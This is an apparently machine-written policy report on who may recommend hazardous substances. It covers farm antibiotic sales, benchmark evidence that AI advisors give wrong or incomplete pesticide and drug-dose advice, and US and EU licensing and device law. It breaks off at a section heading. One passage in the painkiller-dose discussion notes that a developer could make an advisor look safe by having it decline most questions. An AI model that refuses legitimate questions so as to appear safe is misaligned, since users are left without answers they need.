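Sales of medically important antibiotics for American farm animals fell by a third between 2016 and 2017, according to Farm Forward's *The Most Medicated Bird on the Table* (2026), a campaign group's analysis of federal data. It is hard to tell how much of the fall came from the January 2017 switch to veterinary feed directives, because manufacturers stopped selling these drugs for growth promotion at the same time. Farmers who had used them to fatten healthy pigs had to stop, whatever their vets thought. Food companies were also cutting antibiotics from their supply chains because customers objected to them, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Sales of Antibiotics for Farm Animals Spiked in 2024*.

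The figures for each species suggest that requiring a vet's signature wasn't the main cause. Between 2016 and 2024, sales per kilogram of animal fell by 55% for chickens, 17% for cattle and 13% for pigs, but rose by 14% for turkeys. All four species came under the same directive, so something else must explain the differences, such as disease or what each industry's customers demanded.

Total sales then stayed fairly level for several years. In 2023 they were 6.1 million kilograms, 37% below the 2015 peak, according to CIDRAP's *FDA report shows small decline in sales of antibiotics for food-producing animals* (2024). FDA reported that sales rose 16% in 2024, to roughly 7.1 million kilograms, 27% below the peak. The agency cautions that drugs sold are not always used, and that sales can rise because of disease or larger herds. Tetracycline sales for turkeys grew by 65% in 2024.

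A vet can lawfully approve much of this use, including months of preventive treatment where the label allows it. Farmers may still give antibiotics to prevent disease. Farm Forward reports that in 2026 the FDA said more than 100 antibiotic feed products had no defined limit on how long an animal could receive them.

National sales can't show whether the 2023 switch to prescriptions worked, either. The switch affected only about 4% of these antibiotics, so even if farmers had bought half as much of that 4%, total sales would have fallen by just 2%. A new label also doesn't prove that a vet who knew the herd authorized each sale. To check that, an inspector would have to compare farm stores' sales with vets' prescriptions.

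British farmers already needed a vet's prescription for antibiotics in 2014. Sales have since fallen by 56%, despite a slight rise in the latest year, according to FarmingUK's *Animal antibiotic sales remain 56% below 2014 levels despite slight rise* (2026). The prescription requirement was in place throughout, so it can't have caused the fall. Industry groups set reduction targets for each kind of livestock during this period and the government published sales every year, which probably mattered more.

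### Denmark limits what vets can earn

Danish vets used to sell the antibiotics they prescribed, and "the more antibiotics vets sold, the more money they made," said Bent Nielsen, a Danish official, in Farmers Weekly's *Selling restrictions cut Danish use of antibiotics*. In 1994–95 Denmark barred practising vets from owning companies that distributed prescription medicines. They could still resell medicines from a pharmacy to farmers, but only at a fixed profit.

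Nielsen said antibiotic use in pigs halved within six years. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, called the effect "immediate and dramatic" and criticised the FDA for adding veterinary oversight without dealing with vets' financial incentives. That criticism probably applies more to injections than to feed, because a feed mill usually sells it and the vet only signs the directive.

Other measures also supported the profit limit. *Interventions Aimed at Reducing Antimicrobial Usage and Resistance in Production Animals in Denmark* (Andersen and Hald, 2017) lists several from the same years. Denmark banned avoparcin, an antibiotic that farmers used as a growth promoter, and restricted the medicines that pharmacies made up specially for vets. It also introduced contracts under which vets visited farms regularly to prevent disease. These contracts gave vets another source of income,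 which may have made the profit limit bearable. By 2000, the industry had voluntarily stopped using growth promoters in pigs and poultry.

Antibiotic use in Denmark fell from 1994 to 1999, then rose between 2003 and 2009, even though vets still couldn't profit freely from their prescriptions. The rise was partly because the country was producing more pigs. WHO (2003) had already suggested that farmers might be treating sick pigs more often after the use of growth promoters ended.

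In 2010 the Danish government began targeting farms through its Yellow Card scheme, which lets authorities order a pig farmer to cut antibiotic use if the farm exceeds a national threshold over nine months. The scheme relies on VetStat, a database that has recorded veterinary prescriptions by farm since 2000. Antibiotic use fell again, and Andersen and Hald report that the scheme was probably the main reason. Danish farmers had needed prescriptions the whole time, while use fell, rose and fell again.

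### Licensed and unlicensed suppliers

Illegal websites are the clear case of failure by unlicensed suppliers, but most of the other failures involved people with licences. The pharmacists who sold antibiotics to testers were licensed only to dispense them, but in effect prescribed them too. Done's clinicians had every licence they needed. Before 1994, Danish vets were allowed to profit from the drugs they prescribed.

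Licensed suppliers are easier to study than illegal ones, so this evidence doesn't show that they are more dangerous. A researcher can pick pharmacies from an official list, and a prosecutor can subpoena a company in California, but an illegal website can close and reopen under another name before anyone counts its customers.

Still, a harder examination would have done little to prevent the failures by licensed professionals. Athens pharmacists knew what a prescription was in 2008. They changed their behaviour when each antibiotic sale needed an electronic record and inspectors might visit. At Done, clinicians were answerable under their licences for the prescriptions they signed, but the company's executives decided how long appointments lasted and how much clinicians were paid for signing.

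## How good is the advice that AI systems give on hazardous substances?

AI advisors answer general questions about farming and medicine well. They do worse when they have to apply the instructions on a product's label to a particular field or patient, which is what a recommendation requires. Most published tests used models that are small or now old, so today's best systems probably make fewer mistakes, but the tests can't show how many fewer.

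### A sesame field in Anhui

Wu, a 67-year-old farmer in Chuzhou, in China's Anhui province, had been asking an AI app about his crops for more than a year. He doubted the answers at first, but they seemed sound, and in time he followed them without checking. On July 10, 2026, he asked how to clear weeds and insects from his sesame and said he wanted to spray by drone, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Sesame Died Before the Weeds*. The app produced a full spraying plan, and the next day the seedlings began dying faster than the weeds.

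The plan named two herbicides, haloxyfop-P-methyl and fomesafen, and two insecticides, according to 凤凰网's *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), a Chinese report based on Wu's conversation with the app. Haloxyfop made sense because it kills grasses and spares broad-leaved crops such as sesame. But fomesafen kills broad-leaved weeds, so it would probably kill sesame too. Local dealers told the reporter it is meant for soybean fields. A farm technician said people can use it among some other crops if they aim it at the weeds, which a drone spraying a whole field cannot do.

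Wu lost about 150 mu (10 hectares, or 25 acres) of sesame, worth an estimated 150,000 yuan, according to The Star's *AI pest control advice destroys farmer's entire sesame crop*. Some English-language accounts got the details wrong. TechSpot misidentified the herbicide as flufenacet. A machine-written summary, OECD's *AI-Generated Pesticide Advice Destroys 150 Acres of Sesame in Anhui*, gave the area as 150 acres, about six times the true figure. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1654* matches the Chinese report on both points and notes that nobody has publicly confirmed which AI product Wu used.

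The app displayed a warning in small print above the conversation that AI output might contain errors. Wu said he had never noticed it, and that one reminder in the plan itself to be careful would have stopped him. The company's customer service said the software had no knowledge base of its own and combined public information from the internet. When Wu asked the app what had gone wrong, it identified the fomesafen as the cause. The app could evidently produce the relevant fact but had not applied it to the plan, although the question was easier to answer after the crop had died.

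We can't tell from one case how often AI advisors make such mistakes, but the case does show why a good record can mislead a user. If an advisor is right 99% of the time and a farmer asks it 200 questions a year, about two of the answers will be wrong. The farmer has no way of knowing which two, and he will have stopped checking because the others were right.

### A substitute for salt

In 2025, doctors at the University of Washington described a 60-year-old man who arrived at a hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had wanted to remove chloride from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, had spent three months replacing table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide he bought online. Bromide builds up in the body and can cause paranoia and hallucinations. His blood bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, compared with a normal maximum of about 7. He spent three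 weeks in hospital.

The doctors never saw the patient's conversation with ChatGPT, so they couldn't tell what it had recommended, if anything. They asked an old version, ChatGPT 3.5, what could replace chloride. Its answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride in some chemical uses, such as cleaning, so the answer might have been acceptable as general information, but it became dangerous when somebody applied it to food. A prescription rule would not have helped, because the patient was not buying a medicine.

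### What farm specialists found

Four American weed scientists tested chatbots more systematically for GROW, a research network on weed management. GROW's *Battle of the Bots* describes how they put 24 typical questions from farmers to ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Google Gemini and ExtensionBot, which draws on publications from the university extension services that advise American farmers. The scientists scored each answer from zero (poor) to three (excellent).

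ChatGPT scored 60% overall and the others between 51% and 56%. An advisor whose every answer was "good" would have scored only 67%, so these figures don't mean that 40% or more of the answers were false. Scores on herbicide labels were much lower, at 19% to 33% for the three commercial chatbots and 43% for ExtensionBot, so the typical answer was around "fair" or below.

Most of the answers about labels were incomplete rather than wrong. All four systems correctly said that a grower could use the herbicide clethodim against grass in alfalfa. But they left out important limits, such as which grasses it doesn't kill or which products weaken it when mixed in, and none told the user to read the label. Other answers were wrong. For example, DeepSeek recommended metribuzin for pigweed that was resistant to atrazine, although the two herbicides attack weeds in the same way and resistance to one can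 extend to the other.

GROW does not give the date of its test or the model versions. The test included DeepSeek, which few people outside China used before January 2025, so it probably took place in 2025 or later. An older test by Washington State University, from around the time Google renamed its Bard chatbot Gemini, found that ChatGPT gave the wrong waiting time between spraying a herbicide and planting grass for seed.

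At Penn State University, the extension specialists Leah Fronk and Jim Ladlee asked eight AI platforms ten questions about growing cucumbers, including which pesticides to use. Fronk compared the answers with what she would have recommended. The free version of Gemini and Grok 3 did relatively well, while some other platforms' answers were incomplete or potentially harmful under local conditions, according to Penn State Extension's *Should I Trust AI for Farm Decisions?* (2026). Paid versions generally did better than free ones. The researchers thought even the best platforms were not reliable enough for choosing pesticides and application rates, according to Vegetable Growers News' *AI takes root* (2026).

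Fronk and Ladlee must have run their test between February 2025, when Grok 3 came out, and early 2026, when they presented their results. They call the test informal, and it depended on one specialist's ratings. Penn State also launched its own AI advisor, Tilva, in January 2026, and Fronk's article recommends it. The results are still worth considering, but an independent test would be more convincing.

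### Better at agronomy than at products

A much larger test seems to contradict both of these. AI AgriBench, run by a consortium led by the University of Illinois, uses 416 questions reviewed by experienced agronomists. The questions cover weeds, insects, diseases, soils and other subjects across 31 crops, according to the Center for Digital Agriculture's *Building Trust in AI Agronomy Through Transparent Benchmarking* (2026). Several systems scored above 95% for accuracy, and more than half scored above 90%. Three language models marked the answers by comparing each one with the experts' version.

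The difference is mostly in the test questions. *AI-AgriBench* explains that the benchmark's first version leaves out decisions about a particular field, including which products to use. The question generator also had instructions to avoid references to specific regions. A high score therefore shows that a system can explain how to manage mites in almonds, but not that it can choose a miticide for forty acres in Stanislaus County. The consortium, whose members include the pesticide maker Bayer Crop Science, plans to add field-specific decisions later.

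*KrishokChat* (Reza, Nimi and Shahid, 2026) tested advice about particular treatments, using questions in Bengali drawn from 284 official farming publications in Bangladesh. It checked whether each answer gave the right chemical, dose and unit. Without access to the publications, the best model, Gemini-2.5-FL, was right 44% of the time, and 16% of its answers included chemical advice that the source didn't support. When the models had the exact passage containing the answer, the best score rose to only 54%, and between 4% and 7% of each model's answers still contained unsupported chemical advice.

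These results probably understate current systems, because Reza and colleagues tested only small or older models. They also marked strictly, so an answer that omitted a unit could count as incorrect. On the other hand, a real advisor would first have to find the right passage. *Pezego-HITL* (2026) reports that a Ghanaian system that checks its advice against official rules complied with them 89% of the time on simulated questions.

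A dosing mistake can be hard to spot. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026) gives the example of an insecticide recommended at 5 millilitres per litre of water instead of 0.5. The product is right and the sentence reads well, but the spray is ten times the correct strength.

### Another dose of a painkiller

Medicine offers better tests because labels for common painkillers state exact limits. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents 230 questions about acetaminophen (paracetamol) and ibuprofen, most of them from Reddit. The label allowed the proposed dose in 74 cases and prohibited it in 114. The other 42 questions either left out essential information, such as when the person had taken the last tablet, or needed a clinician's judgment.

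The researchers asked eight models each question five times and counted the most common answer. The table shows results for five of the eight models, rounded to whole percentages.

| Model | Correct overall | Prohibited doses approved | Unclear cases recognised | Runs matching the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45% | 61% | 7% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53% | 14% | 57% | 86% |
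| GPT-4o-mini | 54% | 48% | 10% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 62% | 23% | 69% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 55% | 15% | 79% | 94% |

These are poor scores, given that answering "no" to everything would have been right 49.6% of the time. In one case, GPT-4o-mini approved 2,000 milligrams of paracetamol twice a day. It had checked the daily limit of 4,000 milligrams but missed the single-dose limit of 1,000 milligrams.

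The overall score makes the newest model, GPT-5.6-terra, look worse than it was. Of the 114 prohibited doses, it approved 17 and rejected 55. For most of the rest, it said it didn't have enough information, which counts as an error but is much less likely to hurt anyone. Still, 17 is a lot of doses to approve against a rule printed on the packet. Five of the eight were open models from 2024, and none was as capable as the best now available.

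Supplying the label's facts raised every model's accuracy, to 67% for GPT-5.6-terra, but that model still approved 14.9% of prohibited doses. Six of the eight models also became worse at noticing that a question was incomplete. When given a checklist of things to consider, GPT-5.4-mini approved no prohibited doses, but its overall accuracy fell to 30.9% because it so often said it couldn't tell. A developer could therefore make an advisor look very safe by having it avoid most questions, but it would be little use to people who need an answer.

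### Choosing drugs for hospital patients

*RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives more capable models a harder test, with 1,547 questions drawn from the records of 584 American hospital patients. The model reads a patient's history, allergies, test results and earlier drugs. It must then pick every medicine the doctors prescribed at that moment, with the right dose and route, from a list that also contains five wrong ones.

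GPT-5 chose exactly the right set of medicines 48.7% of the time, compared with 47.9% for GPT-5.4 and 46.1% for Gemini-3.1-Pro. Guessing would have succeeded about 1% of the time. When only one medicine was correct, GPT-5 chose it in 69% of cases. These models all score above 89% on questions from medical licensing exams, so passing an exam appears to be weak evidence that a system can prescribe. The older GPT-4o chose the right set only 21.7% of the time, so progress has been quick.

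Some mistakes were simple oversights. GPT-5.4 chose enoxaparin, a type of heparin, for a patient whose record listed a heparin allergy. Gemini-3.1-Pro chose concentrated sugar solution for a patient whose blood sugar was already high. When the researchers repeated the allergy list at the end of the record, the models corrected 85% of their allergy errors. That is encouraging because the change is easy, but it also means a safe answer can depend on where a fact appears in a long document.

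The scoring treats the doctors' choice as correct, though another doctor might reasonably have chosen differently. The options it counts as wrong do seem to be wrong, since a physician who reviewed 95 of them judged 97% clearly inappropriate.

None of these medical tests covers animals. An advisor on veterinary drugs would also have to get the species and the withdrawal period right. A farmer may notice that an overdosed cow is ill, but can't see drug residue in her milk.

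### How often people get it wrong

Human prescribers make many mistakes too. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026) quotes an estimated 237 million medication errors a year in England, of which 66 million could be clinically significant. That total includes errors in dispensing and giving medicines as well as in choosing them. A more useful rate comes from a 2012 study of English general practices led by Tony Avery, which found prescribing or monitoring errors in about 5% of prescription items and severe errors in about 1 in 550.

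The doctors' 5% can't be compared directly with GPT-5's failure rate of 51%, because Avery's team checked ordinary prescriptions, many of them routine, while Chen and colleagues wrote their wrong options to be tempting. A fair comparison would give people and software the same cases. *Human-Level and Beyond* (2025) did this for prescription review, using 14 common types of error, and found that the best models could match or beat clinical pharmacists on some tasks. The leading models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, all since replaced by newer versions. Reviewing a prescription is easier than writing one because somebody has already proposed an answer, so AI may be ready to act as a second check before it is ready to recommend.

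No such comparison exists for pesticides. Neither GROW nor Penn State put its questions to ordinary crop advisers or shop staff, who might not have scored 60% either. The professionals in Brazil who signed prescriptions for out-of-season crops would probably have done badly. Many users also have no expert to ask. Reza and colleagues point out that the public advisory service in Bangladesh can't meet farmers' demand, so a farmer there who doesn't use a mediocre AI advisor may have to ask the pesticide seller or guess.

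### Why AI errors are different

Even if an AI advisor and a human one were wrong equally often, their mistakes would differ. One reason is that many versions of a product's label are online, and a model may have learned from an old one. But as Michael Flessner, one of GROW's testers, said, "only one label – the one on the jug – matters." A human advisor can also be out of date, but usually has the container or a dealer's current copy within reach.

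An AI advisor may also apply the rules of the wrong place. An American farmer certified to use restricted pesticides can spray atrazine on corn. A farmer in Quebec needs an agronomist's prescription for it, and one in France can't use it because the European Union doesn't allow it. A local agronomist knows which rule applies, but an AI advisor has to get the farm's location from the user. The tests suggest that models often don't request missing information, or even detect that it's missing.

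AI advisors also give inconsistent answers. Bill Curran, another of GROW's testers, found that chatbots often answered differently when he repeated a question, so two people who ask the same thing could get opposite advice. In the painkiller study, even the most consistent model, GPT-5.6-terra, departed from its usual answer about once in 16 runs, and it was right only 55% of the time. An AI advisor's tone also does little to help users spot wrong answers. The models that Kousar and colleagues tested reported nearly as much confidence in their wrong answers as in their right ones, whereas a human adviser who is unsure may hesitate or offer to call back.

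The most important difference is probably scale. An agronomist who wrongly believes that sesame tolerates fomesafen can damage the fields of a few dozen clients, and will probably stop recommending it after the first crop dies. AI advisory services already reach hundreds of thousands of farmers. If a widely used model makes the same error, it can repeat it in every sesame-growing district in the same week of the season, before anyone has reported a problem. The developer can correct the error for every user at once, which no one can do for a profession, but only after finding out about it. Wu's case became public because he took it to a news programme.

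## Does existing law already cover an AI that recommends?

Some existing laws cover AI that makes recommendations. California forbids any "person" to give farm pesticide advice without a licence, and a company whose software gives that advice is probably covered, although no court or regulator appears to have decided this. US medical device law covers most software made to recommend treatments to patients, but the FDA chooses not to enforce it against some low-risk products. The European Union's AI Act can treat medical software as high-risk, but it doesn't list pesticide advice.

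Whether existing law covers an AI that recommends depends on the product. A general chatbot will discuss mites, beta-blockers or tax returns. A pesticide seller's crop app has a narrower purpose, and the seller has a commercial interest in its answers. An AI medical assistant for patients also has a narrow purpose, but different laws apply to it.

### Who is the "person" in California's ban?

The California Food and Agricultural Code's general definition of a "person" covers nearly every company that runs a software program, but not the program itself. The definition, in LegalFix's *CA Food & Agri Code § 38* (2019), lists individuals, partnerships, associations, corporations, limited liability companies and other organised groups. On the most natural reading, a company that offers recommendations through software is acting as an adviser, just as it would be if it sent them by post.

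The rest of the licensing scheme fits only human beings. Under the *Food and Agricultural Code*, an adviser holds "himself or herself" forth as an authority, passes an examination and registers in person with the county. The California Department of Pesticide Regulation has asked licence applicants for government identification to prove they are old enough. Its manual for enforcement staff describes an adviser as "any individual", although its April 2026 licence packet keeps the statute's "any person". A company could therefore argue that the legislature meant to regulate only humans and software is outside the ban.

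This argument seems weak, because a law can forbid everyone from doing something without a licence and still let only some of them qualify for one. A corporation can't sit the bar examination, but that doesn't entitle it to practise law. According to the manual, if a farm management firm makes recommendations as part of its service, the California Department of Pesticide Regulation requires a licensed individual, either an employee or a contractor, to make them. The department's chief counsel similarly concluded in 2003 that a licensed adviser must sign any recommendation a firm gives to a third party, unless the code exempts it. It would be odd if a firm could avoid this rule by having an AI make the recommendation instead of a person.

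A company could try to comply by having a licensed adviser sign the software's recommendations. But under the manual, a signature can be any mark that identifies the adviser, including a printed name or licence number, as long as the adviser made it or consented to it. Software could add a consenting adviser's number to thousands of recommendations a day without the adviser reading any of them. Brazil's pesticide sellers did something similar with prescriptions.

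The code does let the state revoke such an adviser's licence for repeatedly recommending an ineffective or clearly excessive use of a pesticide. Advisers also break the law if they make recommendations in a category they aren't certified for. Wu asked about both weeds and insects in his sesame, so in California the person signing the answer would have needed to pass two category examinations.

### A pesticide seller's crop app

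The American company Farmers Business Network launched Norm, an AI advisor built on ChatGPT, in 2023. The company published *Meet Norm, the World's First AI Ag Advisor* (2023) on a website that also promotes farm chemical prices, and an affiliate sells products in states where it has a licence. Yet the company told AgFunderNews, for *Why Farmers Business Network launched Norm, an AI advisor for farmers*, that Norm was "not intended for real agronomic guidance at this time". Its *Terms and Conditions of Using Norm* required users to accept a test version "as is" and always follow the label. In those terms, the company acknowledged that Norm had "no ability to evaluate the truthfulness of its statements".

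These statements date from Norm's early period and don't show that it ever gave unlawful advice in California, but they raise the question of how much legal protection a disclaimer gives there. A disclaimer might defeat the suggestion that the company claims to be an authority, though calling the product an advisor makes that harder. But either offering a recommendation or soliciting sales is enough to make someone an adviser, and a disclaimer has little effect on whether the company has done so. If an app gives an almond grower the amount of miticide to spray on Block 7, a reminder to read the label doesn't make the answer general information.

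A seller also needs a dealer's licence, and the manual applies this requirement to internet businesses inside and outside California. Section 12110 of the *Food and Agricultural Code* makes a dealer responsible for the acts of each person it employs to sell pesticides "and all claims and recommendations for use of pesticides". The quoted phrase could cover every recommendation the business makes, including those from software, or only those its employees make. The legislature had no reason to choose between these meanings when it added the section in 1969, because every recommendation then came from an employee.

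Another, clearer section forbids dealers from making false or misleading statements about a pesticide that are likely to influence people, or publishing misleading literature about one. The ban applies whether a person or a program wrote the words. The state can suspend the licence of a dealer who breaks it, even if the adviser rules turn out not to cover the dealer's app.

### A general chatbot asked about mites

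A general chatbot is a harder case because it is often unclear when a conversation moves from general information to a recommendation. If a user gives the crop, the pest and the acreage but not the location, the developer could argue that the advice falls outside California's definition because it concerns no particular property. The developer could also argue that it offers a program for answering questions, not pesticide recommendations. That second argument gets weaker once the developer knows that growers regularly use the chatbot for pesticide advice, but a court might still hesitate to treat a company as a pest control adviser when pesticides are one of many subjects its product can discuss. The adviser rules don't cover pesticides packaged for home use, so the question doesn't arise for home gardeners.

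The California department doesn't appear to have stated publicly whether an AI advisor needs a licence. Its manual, revised in March 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release, discusses landscape architects, foresters and seed treaters in its guidance on advisors but doesn't mention software. The EPA and the European pesticide authorities don't appear to have addressed the question either. The EPA's silence matters less because there is no federal licence for advisors.

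The gap is more awkward in Europe because member states certify advisors by checking what they know. In Germany, only certificate holders may advise on plant protection. Much as in California, it would be unclear whether a company running a crop app is the one giving advice and, if so, how it could hold a certificate that only a person can earn.

### When medical software escapes device law

American law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease. In 2016, Congress exempted some clinical decision support software, meaning programs that help health professionals decide what to do for a patient. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the agency's current guidance, sets out the four conditions. To be exempt, the software must meet all of them:

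1. It isn't intended to process medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests or monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

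The first two conditions concern the software's inputs. One blood glucose result is medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, so software that interprets the stream is a device. A program that reads only a patient's notes and a drug's label can usually meet both conditions.

The fourth condition is probably the hardest for a large language model to meet. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and tested the software and what data they used, and that the output point out missing information. A language model can produce a fluent explanation for almost any recommendation, but the explanation may not reflect how the model arrived at it, so a doctor who finds it convincing hasn't necessarily reviewed the basis for the advice.

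The agency is also concerned about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. It considers this bias worse when a doctor has to act quickly, so software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition even if it explains its recommendations well.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software that gave doctors one treatment instead of a list of options failed the third condition and counted as a device. The guidance of January 6, 2026 keeps that interpretation, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The agency reissued the guidance on January 29 with a minor correction.

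The guidance includes dozens of examples, and small differences between them can change the result.

| What the software does | How the FDA treats it |
|---|---|
| Warns a doctor not to give a non-selective beta-blocker to a patient with asthma | Exempt, if it also meets the fourth condition |
| Recommends uses of a prescription drug to a doctor in line with its current approved label | Exempt, if it also meets the fourth condition |
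| Recommends one antibiotic to a doctor from symptoms, hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | No enforcement, if only that option is clinically appropriate |
| Does the same, but also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | A device under FDA oversight |
| Calculates an insulin dose for a patient with diabetes | A device under FDA oversight |

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that they aren't a fundamental deregulatory shift. That seems right for most products, but the antibiotic example matters because whether a patient has only one appropriate antibiotic is often what a doctor has to decide. A developer that relies on the new policy has to build in some way of deciding this first.

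The policy is also less secure than an exemption. Congress's four conditions are law, while the guidance is non-binding, and the FDA could change its enforcement policy without new legislation.

### Why advice to patients is different

A medical assistant for patients can't meet the third condition, because Congress exempted only recommendations to health professionals. Under the guidance, software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers is a device. The fourth condition suggests this is because a doctor can compare a recommendation with the patient's history and the guideline behind it, but most patients can't. The insulin calculator fails both conditions, since it advises a patient and the decision is urgent.

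A product can be a device without the FDA having reviewed it. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's digital health policies continue to apply to software for patients. Those policies leave many low-risk functions alone, such as general wellness apps. A program that reminds someone to take a tablet may therefore reach the public without review, but one that tells a patient to change the dose is much harder to describe as low-risk.

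The developer of a general chatbot has a different defence, because whether a product is a medical device depends on what its maker intends it for. If a company advertises an assistant that helps patients manage their medicines, the advertising is evidence of a medical purpose. A developer that promotes a chatbot for writing, coding and everyday questions can argue that it intended no medical purpose, even if many users ask about painkillers. Two products could therefore give the same wrong answer about paracetamol when only one of them is regulated as a device.

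Drug law also depends on the maker's intention, as with propranolol for stage fright, but there a licensed doctor decides whether to prescribe the drug. Someone who asks a general chatbot about a dose has no such protection, so the maker's intention seems a poor way to decide which products need checking.

### State laws against posing as a professional

Some American states have approached the problem by restricting how AI uses professional titles. California's AB 489, in force since January 1, 2026, forbids AI developers and deployers to use words that imply a licensed human health professional is providing the care or advice. Professional licensing boards can enforce the law, and each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation. The law stops patients from trusting an answer because they think a doctor wrote it, but it doesn't improve the answer. An AI advisor can comply by making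 plain that it is software, and can still recommend a drug.

Illinois restricts the practice of therapy as well as the title. Its 2025 law, HB 1806, bars AI from providing therapy to the public and from making therapeutic decisions, but lets licensed professionals use AI for administrative tasks. Violators face fines of up to $10,000. The law is in force but covers only mental health care, so it doesn't affect advice on blood pressure drugs or weedkillers.

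As it stood in March 2026, New York's S7263 would have barred chatbots from giving "substantive" advice that would count as unlicensed practice of a profession if a human gave it (Yolin 2026, *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*). The bill applied to whoever owned, operated or deployed the chatbot, but not to a developer that only licensed the underlying technology to them. A clinic could therefore have been liable for its chatbot's advice while the company that built the model was not. According to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, telling users that the chatbot wasn't human would not have removed liability.

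The law firm Dechert distinguishes New York's bill from narrower laws in Nevada, Illinois and Tennessee because it covers many professions at once. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Nationwide Wave Ahead* mentions medicine, law, dentistry, psychology and social work. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025), identifies the professions by their articles in state law, including those for veterinary medicine and pharmacy. Pesticide advice isn't a licensed profession under those articles, so the bill wouldn't affect a crop app that gives it.

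The main objection is to the word "substantive". The Bloomberg Government opinion article *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) argues that the bill goes far beyond impersonation and leaves courts to guess where information ends and professional practice begins. A legislature can draw this line more precisely, as California did when it defined a pesticide recommendation. Medicine would need its own definition, perhaps naming a drug and dose for an identified patient.

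The bill isn't law. The Senate sent it to the Rules Committee on June 5, 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025), and it was still there in September. If it doesn't pass by the end of the year, when New York's two-year legislative session ends, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January.

### Europe's high-risk list

The EU's AI Act classes a system as high-risk in two main ways. The first applies when the AI is a product covered by certain EU product safety laws, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess that product before sale. These laws cover medical devices. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs an outside assessment under the EU's device rules, so a medical assistant for patients would usually be high-risk.

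The second route is a list of sensitive uses in areas such as employment, education, policing and access to essential services. Advice on pesticides isn't on the list, and the laws on pesticide approval and use aren't among the product laws that trigger the first route. A crop app can therefore recommend a highly toxic insecticide without being classified as high-risk, while software that screens job applications generally is. The European Commission can add uses only in areas already on the list. Agriculture isn't one of them, so covering crop advice would probably take new legislation.

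The omission is probably because lawmakers concentrated on decisions that institutions make about people and left physical hazards mostly to product safety law. Pesticide law already regulates the product, the seller and the user, but lawmakers wrote it assuming that any advisor would be human.

High-risk systems will need risk management, technical documentation, human oversight and accuracy checks. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Meanwhile, Europe's existing device law still applies to medical software. A crop app has to meet the AI Act's lighter requirements, such as telling users they are dealing with a machine unless this is obvious.

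### Advice to animal owners

No veterinary regulator appears to have ruled on whether AI may advise animal owners directly. Device law is also weaker for animals than for people. The FDA regulates devices for animals, but makers don't need its approval before selling them. The EU's medical device rules cover only products for human beings, so they don't make software that recommends a dose for a dog high-risk.

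Laws on who may practise veterinary medicine come closer. In Britain, the Veterinary Surgeons Act 1966 reserves diagnosis and "the giving of advice based upon such diagnosis" for registered professionals. An AI advisor does both when it decides that a cow has mastitis and tells the farmer what to give her. The Act describes such advice more clearly than California's pesticide code does. But it forbids any unregistered "individual" to practise, while California's code applies to any "person", so the British ban may not cover companies.

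## Can a government restrict advice without violating free speech?

Even a law that clearly covered AI advisors might not hold up in an American court. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and a recommendation usually consists only of words, so requiring a licence to recommend means requiring a licence to speak. In 2026, one federal court upheld such a licensing requirement for doctors, and another refused to enforce one against a counsellor.

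Much depends on how closely a court examines the law. Under strict scrutiny, which usually applies when a law restricts speech because of its content, the government must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which it rarely can. Under intermediate scrutiny, the law must advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Laws about conduct, such as spraying a field or handing over a drug, ordinarily need only a rational basis.

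### Personal and general advice

In the 1980s, Christopher Lowe published newsletters that told subscribers which shares to buy and sell. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had revoked his registration as an investment adviser after he was convicted of offenses that included taking a client's money, and it tried to stop him from publishing. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled for Lowe because the newsletters gave every subscriber the same advice, and Congress had exempted genuine publications of that kind from registration.

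The majority therefore didn't need to decide the constitutional question, but three justices addressed it. Justice Byron White wrote that someone who personally handles a client's affairs and exercises judgment for that client is practising a profession, which the state may license. Without that personal connection, he wrote, a licensing requirement becomes a restriction on speech. California's definition of a pesticide recommendation makes a similar distinction.

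*Conant v. Walters* (2002) showed that personal advice can also have strong protection. After California's voters legalised medical marijuana in 1996, the federal government threatened to revoke the DEA registration of doctors who recommended it. A federal appeals court upheld an order blocking this policy because it punished doctors for expressing one opinion to their patients. The court said a doctor could still be guilty of helping to break the law if they intended the patient to use the recommendation like a prescription, to obtain marijuana. Merely foreseeing that the patient might do so wasn't enough.

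### The end of "professional speech"

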